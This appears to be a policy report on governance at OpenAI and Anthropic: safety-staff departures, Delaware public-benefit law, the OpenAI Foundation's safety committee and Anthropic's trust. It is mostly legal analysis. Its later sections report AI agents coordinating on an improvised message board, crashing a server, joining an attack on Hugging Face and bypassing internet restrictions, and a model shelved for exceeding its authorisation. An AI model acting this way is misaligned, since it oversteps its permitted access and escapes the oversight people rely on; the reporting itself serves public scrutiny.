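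OpenAI gave a separate reason for each change, such as Simo's health. When Dresser left, Brockman said the company's way of deploying its technology was changing rapidly. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) called the departures an overdue removal of weak leaders. Simo, Lightcap and Dresser worked mainly on products, operations and sales, so their exits are weak evidence of whether OpenAI was losing safety-minded leaders. But others who left that summer did work on safety or ethics, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there for less than a year.

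As in the 2023 board crisis, a founder gained power while people responsible for safety or the mission left. This time he took over commercial work from hired managers as the company prepared to go public.

### Two resignations at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (CNN). He also mentioned crises beyond AI and pressure to set aside what matters most, and said he planned to study poetry. Anthropic thanked him for his research and said he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards.

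Sharma gave no example of a decision he thought was wrong. His letter could describe either neglect of the company's principles or the strain of trying to live by them, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic's conduct.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and the AI industry in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and said both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He had moved to Anthropic that year because of its reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. He was a researcher working on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model, so his departure did not remove anyone with authority over safety.

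Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried about what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (Mills (2026), in *Scoop*). He also thought excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify going faster. Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are ..." (Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*).

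Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger stayed and Coxon left, so a resignation may reflect disagreement about how to respond to a risk rather than about how large it is.

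Coxon feared that competition would weaken Anthropic's safety work even without a change of leader. The company's founders were still there when he made this prediction.

### Why some people speak and others don't

Some people who leave a company do not feel free to criticise it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left without signing, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

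Altman said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company then released former employees from the agreements. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. It said it had never tied them to shares employees had already earned, and would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

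For departures before May 2024, silence is therefore very weak evidence of whether a person was satisfied. Owning shares also discourages criticism by people who signed no agreement. Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and said that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but criticised it just as strongly.

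Publicity can make safety disputes look like a more common reason for leaving than they are, because people who leave for better pay or a shorter commute rarely write essays about it and reporters have little reason to cover their departures. Employers and former employees also disagree about the reasons for a departure. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026 after she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague and said the dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

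### Were the departures unusual?

High turnover is normal in the technology industry. OpenAI also grew almost sixfold, from about 770 employees in November 2023 to roughly 4,500 in March 2026, and a company growing that fast will reorganise many of its teams. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks technology careers, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits stayed for at least two years, against 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. OpenAI's figure would mean that about 18% of its recruits left each year.

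Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that departures had reduced OpenAI's AGI safety staff from about 30 to about 16. At 18% annual turnover, a group of 30 would lose five or six people a year, but this one had lost about 14, most of them within months. The count is one former employee's estimate, and colleagues often follow a leader out, so the departures were not independent. Still, ordinary turnover does not easily explain so large a difference. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial (Fortune (2024)).

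Some who left continued their safety work at other companies, as Leike and Schulman did at Anthropic. Scandinaro moved in the opposite direction. These moves may not reduce the industry's total safety research, but they affect each company's ability to keep its own promises.

### What changed in the safety work

Outsiders can measure little of what safety teams do. The clearest evidence is the time a company allows for testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI considered that description unfair and said its practices remained rigorous. The same month, it released a model called GPT-4.1 without a safety report, arguing that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

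These changes came after Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Weng and Brundage had left, and while the Preparedness team had no head, which fits the idea that a company becomes less careful when it loses the people who insist on care. But Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the most capable models available, weeks before publishing a safety report on it, even though Hassabis still ran Google DeepMind and the company had not lost its safety leaders in the same way.

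The attack on Hugging Face came in the same month as Heidecke's announcement, so his departure is unlikely to have caused it. OpenAI had trained and tested the models involved under the arrangements that he and Altman's other managers had run. A fair test of the July reorganisation would compare later models with earlier ones by how many weeks testers had, how often they asked for a delay and how often they got one. OpenAI has not published those figures for either period.

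## Public-benefit charters: what they require and who can enforce them

Anthropic and, since October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit company are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit, and this duty stays the same when a company changes its chief executive or loses its safety leaders. How well the duty protects a safety commitment depends on how strictly a court would judge the directors and on who could sue them.

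### What directors must do

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and the current rules are in sections 361 to 368 of its company law, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. A company must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. Almost any good effect on people other than shareholders qualifies, whether artistic, religious, medical or scientific.

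Directors must run the company in a way that "balances" the stated benefit, the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of the people the company materially affects. The statute does not rank these interests or set a minimum for any of them. A broadly worded benefit gives directors even more discretion. Anthropic's directors could cite "the long term benefit of humanity" as a reason either to hold back a dangerous model or to release it early because it might help to cure a disease.

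A director's decision satisfies the law if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Even a wrong decision can meet this standard if a sensible person could have agreed with it. Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict of interest, so directors with billions of dollars in shares can usually vote for profit and still count as disinterested.

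At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the benefit. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress and assesses the results. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require this. An AI company could release several generations of models between statements.

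### A three-month delay, decided twice

Suppose an AI company worth $1.5 trillion is about to release a model when its testers find that the model gives useful help with making a dangerous virus. Fixing the problem would take three months and cost $6 billion in profit. The safety-minded founder asks the board to wait. The directors read the test report, discuss the lost profit and the danger to the public, and vote for the delay. A shareholder who sues over the lost profit will almost certainly lose, because the directors had the facts and no conflict of interest, and the company got a safer product in return.

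Suppose the founder has left and a successor receives the same report. He tells the board that a rival already sells a similar model, that customers are waiting, and that the revenue will pay for more research. The directors read the report, discuss the same interests and vote to release on time. A shareholder who sues, claiming the company has betrayed its public benefit, will probably lose too. She would have a better case if the directors had never asked to see the test results, but a careful successor can prevent that by having the board read the report and keep good minutes.

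A public-benefit charter lets leaders give up profit for safety but does little to make them do so. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider outsiders' interests only as far as this also serves shareholders. But they could usually defend a delay made for safety by arguing that an accident would hurt the share price, so the charter's permission adds less than it seems to.

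Public-benefit corporations differ more from ordinary companies when they are for sale. Under the Revlon doctrine, established in a 1986 case, directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price for shareholders.

| Decision | Ordinary Delaware company | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a release to protect outsiders | Lawful if the directors can connect it to shareholders' long-term interests | Lawful even if shareholders lose overall |
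| Release on time after reading the test report | Lawful | Lawful |
| Release without asking for the test results | Open to challenge if the directors were grossly negligent | Open to challenge because the directors were not informed |
| Sell to a lower bidder because the higher one would end safety testing | Generally a breach of duty | Lawful if the decision is informed, disinterested and not senseless |

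The charter protects directors from lawsuits, but shareholders can still vote them out because the public benefit form does not change who elects the board. Anthropic had to add its trust to change who elects its directors.

### Who can go to court

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance, and they must own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or together. In a listed company, owning shares worth at least $2 million is also enough.

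The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's filing, put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion. Two per cent of that is $30 billion, so the lower $2 million threshold applies, which is 1/750,000 of the company's value. Just before the listing, at the same valuation, shareholders would have needed $30 billion in shares to sue. Going public allows many more people to sue, but it also brings in investors who mainly want profit.

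A pension fund, a charity, a few early employees, or 10,000 people with $200 of shares each could reach $2 million, but they would have little financial reason to sue. In the invented case, the delay costs 0.4% of the company's value, so a shareholder with $2 million who forced the company to wait would lose $8,000 and also have to pay legal fees. A campaign group that bought shares after the decision would face another obstacle, because shareholders who sue on a company's behalf generally must have owned shares when the conduct they complain about took place.

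The public named in the charter cannot sue under it, because directors owe no duty to a person merely for having an interest in the public benefit. Someone harmed by the company's model could still sue under other law, such as negligence, but could not ask a court to decide whether the directors had balanced the interests properly. State officials supervise charities, but the Delaware subchapter does not assign any official to enforce a company's public benefit.

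Four nonprofits tried another route in November 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit to block their development of AI models (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). They relied on California's law against unfair competition (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026), which covers ordinary companies such as Google and Meta as well as those with a public benefit charter. The suit is too recent to show whether this approach will work.

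### The first court ruling

According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026), no Delaware court ruled directly on the duties of public benefit corporation directors for 13 years. The first ruling came in July 2026, in a dispute over money that the directors won.

MPower Financing lends to international students who want to study in the United States. In early 2025 it urgently needed cash to meet the terms of its existing loans. Two investment funds, which had already lent it about $109 million, offered new money if they could also turn their old loans into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. The deal would raise the funds' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. It would also let them appoint seven directors and give each fund a veto over hiring and firing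 managers. Holders of more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

Some of the other shareholders sued, and Judge Cook dismissed the case in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). He held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to seek only the best price, because they must balance other interests too. The shareholders alleged that the committee did not search hard enough for a better deal, but not that it failed to inform itself about the students or the public benefit, so they had not shown that its decision was uninformed.

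Cook also read the requirement of "ordinary, sound judgment" as a test for corporate waste. To fail it, a company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". Few business decisions would fail this test, and releasing a profitable model on schedule would easily pass.

The funds benefited as well, because they could not have helped the directors to breach a duty that the law treated them as having met. An investor who pressed a board to drop a safety commitment could try the same defence. The case also shows that public-benefit status does not keep a company's leaders in place. MPower's directors lawfully handed control to two lenders, who could then choose most of the board and block the hiring of a new chief executive.

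Gibson Dunn cautions against reading too much into the decision. A higher court could disagree, and Cook left open whether judges should examine a sale of control more strictly. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was independent, and they had not asked to inspect the company's records before suing. A shareholder who obtained the minutes and found that the directors had never discussed the public benefit would have a stronger case.

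Directors who lose a lawsuit over a company's public benefit might still not have to pay anything. If they had no conflict of interest, failing to balance the public benefit against other interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty in deciding whether they owe damages, unless the company's certificate says otherwise. Many companies exempt their directors from damages for anything less serious than bad faith or disloyalty, so the likely remedy would be a court order. Delaware courts have not yet issued one to enforce a company's public benefit.

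### How a company gives up the status

Until 2020, Delaware required a company to get the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding shares to become a public benefit corporation or to stop being one. It then lowered the requirement to a majority (Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations*, 2020). The lower requirement also applies to a merger in which shareholders exchange their shares for shares in an ordinary company. Most other changes to a company's certificate of incorporation need the same majority (Mondaq's *Delaware Legislature Passes Amendment on Public Benefit Corporations*).

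Before the change, shareholders with just over a third of the votes could block a company from dropping its public-benefit status. Blocking it now takes half. Shares that are not voted count against the proposal, which makes it slightly harder to pass. If a fifth of the votes are missing, a successor who wants to drop the status needs more than 62.5% of the votes cast.

The amendments were meant to make the form more attractive. They also ended the right of shareholders who opposed becoming a public benefit corporation to have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out, which had made conversion expensive. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes this as continuing a trend, since Delaware had already made conversion easier in 2015. A company may be more willing to adopt a public benefit if it can abandon it later, but people relying on that commitment then have less assurance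 that it will last.

### xAI drops its public benefit

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public-benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law required an outside assessment every year and a public report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. On paper, this was stricter than Delaware law, which required a private statement every two years.

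xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status in May 2024 without announcing it. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed it as a public benefit corporation, and Musk's lawyer still called it one in court filings against OpenAI. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the change in Nevada's records, and CNBC reported it (MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*). The nonprofit accused xAI of using the status for publicity. Experts noted that the company had never published the expected reports on its public impact, according to a summary on Dailymotion.

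xAI gave no public explanation. It may simply have wanted less paperwork, and since its public benefit was so vague, dropping it may have changed little in practice. But the case shows how easily a company can end the status unnoticed. When xAI merged with Musk's social network X and later with SpaceX, its directors no longer had a public benefit to weigh. Musk was in charge when xAI adopted the status and when it gave it up, so a change of leader cannot explain the decision.

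### Defenders and doubters

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued in 2014 that freedom from the Revlon doctrine was among the most important effects of becoming a public benefit corporation. When selling the company, a public benefit corporation's board can consider which bidder would be the most responsible owner, which the doctrine prevents an ordinary board from doing. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. He says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, their duties would have obliged them to accept an offer so far above their advisers' valuation of the company (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

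This is a real advantage, and Cook's ruling supports it. But few buyers could afford a company worth $1.5 trillion, so the largest AI companies, which get the most protection from the public-benefit form, are unlikely to need it. With a smaller company, a buyer may be able to hire the staff instead of buying the company, as Microsoft did with most of Inflection's staff.

The doubters are more concerned with everyday decisions. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three settle conflicts in favour of financial interest, despite their different legal forms. She attributes this to their need for capital. Anthropic, for example, reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on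 revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. One clear case of a company giving up a large profit for the public would count against her sweeping conclusion. But the legal duty itself is weak evidence against it, because a board can satisfy that duty while choosing profit every time.

Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School doubts that becoming a public benefit corporation solved OpenAI's underlying problem (Fortune, 2026). He and Idan Reiter have studied companies that gave someone other than investors the power to protect the company's mission. They found only three: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The first two had already run into serious trouble.

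The Delaware statute lets a founder bind a successor more tightly through optional terms in the company's certificate. These could require an annual public statement and outside certification. They could also treat a failure to balance the public benefit against other interests as disloyalty, which would expose directors to personal liability if they ignored the benefit altogether. The certificate could define the benefit narrowly enough for a court to recognise a breach, for example by naming tests that the company must finish before a release. Unless the certificate set a higher threshold, a successor could still remove these terms with the board's support and a majority of the votes. The company would have to file the change with the state, where someone might notice it sooner than they did at xAI.

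## OpenAI's foundation since 2025: what it can still do

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's for-profit company. Shareholders cannot loosen the safety terms in the company's certificate of incorporation by majority vote unless the Foundation agrees, which is a stricter rule than Delaware law requires. The Foundation has held these rights since October 2025, when OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had planned to leave the nonprofit with almost no say in the business.

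### The plan that OpenAI gave up

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new corporation would run everything while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, supervise charities in their states, and both investigated. OpenAI dropped the plan in 2025 under pressure from the two attorneys general, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In late October Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose a revised version. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

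The Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. They all hold ordinary shares, with no limit on what they can earn.

In exchange, the Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. Its previous stake had reportedly been about 2%, so on paper it became much richer. But if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, the old claim could have been worth far more than a 26% stake. The Foundation also lost its right to govern AGI, which Microsoft's new licence no longer excludes. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the change, called the loss "poignant" but described the outcome as much better than the original plan.

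The same group feared that a warrant would make the Foundation favour speed over caution, because it entitles the Foundation to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold, or about 17% a year for 15 years. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the test as a tenfold increase "after 15 years". If only the price at the end of that period counts, releasing a model a few months early would make little difference to whether the Foundation gets the shares.

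### What the attorneys general obtained

Jennings and Bonta secured 20 commitments, which are nearly identical in the two states. The most important says that the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. In the earlier example of a model that helps people make a virus, OpenAI's directors could not consider the $6 billion that a three-month delay would cost shareholders. They could still vote to release on time if they sincerely believed that staying ahead of less careful rivals served humanity better. OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions it regards as matters of safety and security.

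The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board. The committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even when the company's risk rules would allow it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security. A September 2024 board resolution sets out the committee's powers in detail, but OpenAI has not published it.

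Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect. A director could therefore vote for a launch on the company's board and then vote on the Foundation's board on whether the people who backed it should keep their seats. Directors who hold both positions must attend yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's compliance chief helps provide it. Most of the company's directors must be independent, though the company's board decides who qualifies. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers.

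The Foundation had one year from the restructuring to have at least one director besides Kolter who served only on its board. In September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop a central method of training language models at OpenAI before leaving in 2021. He also joined the safety committee. Сизов quotes him as seeing a substantial risk that AI will escape human control in the near future, and as doubting that the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce that risk enough. His appointment suggests that the board wanted more than to avoid dissent.

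His appointment meets Delaware's condition if he stays off the company's board. California's slightly different wording requires one "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, and "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025.

The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction of its own rights. This gives them time to object, but they would need a court order to stop the change. The Foundation's powers come from a special class of shares, Class N, which only its board can decide to give up.

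| Condition | Who must comply | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | The company's directors | The Foundation, by removing directors; the attorneys general |
| The committee can stop a release | The company | The Foundation, under its contract; the attorneys general, if the Foundation fails to act |
| The Foundation appoints directors and approves changes to the mission | The company | The Foundation, as holder of the Class N shares |
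| At least two directors serve only on the Foundation's board | The Foundation | The attorneys general |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | The Foundation | The attorneys general |

California Attorney General Rob Bonta can take disputes to a court in San Francisco, whose authority OpenAI has accepted. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Her role partly makes up for the fact that the charter's duty to humanity is unenforceable. An employee or customer who suspects a breach can still do little more than write to one of the two offices. OpenAI's agreement with California lasts until both sides consent in writing to end it, so a future attorney general could agree to release the company.

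The company also agreed to publish the 2018 charter and use its principles. But the company's certificate does not include the charter's promise to stop competing and help another project, and the promise would have to be there to be legally binding, according to Not For Private Gain.

### Who would choose Altman's successor

If Altman resigned, the company's board would choose the next chief executive. The Foundation appoints the board's directors but has no direct vote on the choice. Kolter could attend the meeting but not vote. It is unclear whether the directors could consider only the mission, because they might treat the choice as an ordinary business decision. If they did, they could weigh profit as heavily as the directors of any other public benefit corporation.

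Firing Altman is harder than it was in 2023, when a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which cites an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness. With nine such directors, six would have to agree rather than the five needed for a simple majority, so four supporters could keep Altman, or a careless successor, in the job.

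The Foundation could get around this rule because its board can remove and replace directors who refuse to dismiss the chief executive. But most members of the Foundation's board also sit on the board they would be acting against. The few who do not could argue for replacing directors but could not do it alone.

Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote under the company's certificate of incorporation, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, although Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described removal as the Foundation's power alone. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, holders of 90% of the other shares would have to vote for it. Shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation appoints the replacements. Investors who disliked a safety-minded chief executive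 would therefore struggle to replace the board that appointed that person.

The same protection could also help directors who care little for the mission. Not For Private Gain argued that if most Foundation directors put the company first, the Foundation's special powers would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk.

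The attorneys general could object if the Foundation's directors breached their duties, for example by keeping company directors who had undermined the mission. The California agreement does not require notice of a new chief executive, so Bonta's office might not learn of the change before the public does.

Staff could threaten to leave together, as they did in 2023, and investors could withhold money until the board chose somebody they liked. Greg Brockman, who already runs much of the company, would be a strong internal candidate because appointing him would cause the least disruption. He is a founder, but as president he shares responsibility for the record that a more cautious successor might want to change.

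Altman remarked in February 2026 that he would hand the company to an AI system. He cannot do that, because the board appoints the chief executive. Delaware law requires directors to be human, so an AI system could not join the board that supervised it. Giving an AI system control of OpenAI would be hard to describe as anything but a safety decision. On safety decisions, the directors must consider only the mission, and the committee can withhold its approval.

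### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit could also have forced a change of leadership. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity to enrich themselves. Weeks before the trial, he said he would ask the court to remove Altman as chief executive (Perlman, 2026, *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'*). He also wanted $150 billion in damages and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

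On 18 May 2026 all nine jurors found that Musk had missed the deadlines for suing, which were three years for the claim about the charity and two for the claim about enrichment. Musk said he did not understand what OpenAI had become until 2023, while OpenAI argued that someone so close to its beginnings should have known much earlier. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. She said so much evidence supported it that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Fortune).

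The jurors therefore never judged OpenAI's conduct or reached the claim that Microsoft had helped it, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports. Musk said he would appeal, but a higher court would probably deal first with the deadlines. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so the verdict does not prevent them from enforcing their own agreements.

Toner testified at the trial that the directors whom Altman had not told about ChatGPT's launch learned of it from social media (Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026)). Kolter's right to information, agreed in 2025, is meant to prevent this, but it mainly entitles him to what the company's directors receive, so he might not learn of something executives kept from those directors.

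### Delays, pauses and a shelved model

When the restructuring took effect, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). The board had tried to in 2023, but Kolter's testimony at the trial is better evidence against Weissman's claim. Kolter said the committee had formally asked for two delays to model releases, caused others by requesting more data, and met no resistance.

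Not For Private Gain (2026) counts this as compliance with the agreements, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows when the delays happened or why. Their length matters most, because a company might accept a week's delay but resist one that let a competitor release first. The delays may also have happened before October 2025, since the committee already had its powers under the old structure.

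The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder test. Agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations three days later, before the attack on Hugging Face. By September OpenAI had not said whether the committee knew about any of these warnings, though it said the committee would oversee the investigation.

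The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, but these agents did their damage before any release. Its authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded stricter testing if someone had told it about the problem. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had its own staff to help them supervise the company. The Foundation also had not appointed a chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called it a "grantmaking organization" at the trial and said the company was the part that "ensures safety". His description leaves out the powers that the attorneys general had fought to keep with the Foundation.

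In August, OpenAI paused some of the training and testing of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, because Astra might have reached the highest level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's rules. For two weeks, it also paused part of its training for models close to release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the highest risk level, and two days later it began releasing the model with limits on its cyber abilities. Сизов reports that the committee has the final say on such releases, so it presumably approved this one.

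Another agent got past restrictions on internet access during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Eight days later Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

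OpenAI could have sold GPT-6.1 Astra, and holding it back gave competitors time. This is the strongest evidence that the company, with Altman still in charge, would accept a commercial loss for safety. But a model that ignores its limits could also break into customers' systems, and OpenAI had just seen how that damages its reputation, so a chief executive who cared only about profit might have made the same choice. The public accounts describe the pauses and the shelving as the company's decisions and do not make clear whether the committee asked for them, agreed to them or only learned of them.

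The company was also due to publish its first annual report on the mission in late October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked it to explain in that report when the committee had used its powers and what it had known before the attack.

### What a stock-market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidential papers for a listing in June 2026 but said it had not decided when to list, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. New shareholders would not gain the right to elect directors as long as the Foundation kept its Class N shares. The company would need the Foundation's written approval to weaken those shares or to create most other kinds of shares with the right to elect directors. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm publicly that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract will survive a listing.

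If OpenAI sold new shares, the Foundation would own a smaller portion of the company. By September its stake was worth close to $200 billion, or about 23% of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI earlier in the year. If the stake fell to 15%, shareholders who wanted to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes would need 78% of the other votes instead of 90%. But thousands of scattered shareholders are harder to organise than a few large investors.

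In October Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, calling it "ill-advised" amid concern about AI safety (NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026)). SpaceX had already listed and Anthropic was about to, so OpenAI's main competitors would reach the stock market first. Altman may also have had a financial reason, because AI shares were volatile that autumn and investors were worried about both safety and how much AI companies were spending.

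## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: powers, members, record and limits

Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, had earlier been one of the first members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a similar role. The Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, much as the Foundation appoints OpenAI's. But the Foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it gains when the company's value rises. Anthropic's trustees hold a single share with no claim on profits and own no other stock in the company, so a rising share price gives them no reason to hurry. They also lack the money to hire their own experts, and they depend on Anthropic for information and resources.

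### The design of 2023

Anthropic had planned such a body, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, since its first large funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time before then to look for weaknesses in the plan with outside lawyers. It announced the final design in September 2023.

In that announcement, Anthropic began with people who are harmed by a company they have no dealings with, such as by a model they never used. Customers can refuse to buy and suppliers can raise their prices, but these people have no bargaining power. Anthropic's public-benefit charter already allowed directors to consider them, but the directors still answered only to shareholders, so Anthropic created "a different kind of stockholder".

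An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, a form Delaware allows, which exists to achieve an aim. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped to draft the Trust, describes its design. The Trust's purpose copies the company's own, so the trustees must see that Anthropic combines profit with the responsible development of AI and with the interests of the people the company affects. A trustee who pursued safety and ignored shareholders altogether would be departing from that purpose, as would one who ignored the public.

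The Trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and since then the serving trustees have chosen their colleagues and successors, as the directors of many charities do. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive first, but they make the decision themselves. Short terms make it easy for trustees to drop a colleague who neglects the job, or one who is merely difficult.

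All the Trust's power over the board comes from its Class T stock. At first it could elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The right to elect a third was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money much sooner, so the Trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024. Anthropic said it started gradually because a young company works best with few people to consult and an experimental arrangement may need correcting. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust fills four of them.

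### What the trustees can and cannot do

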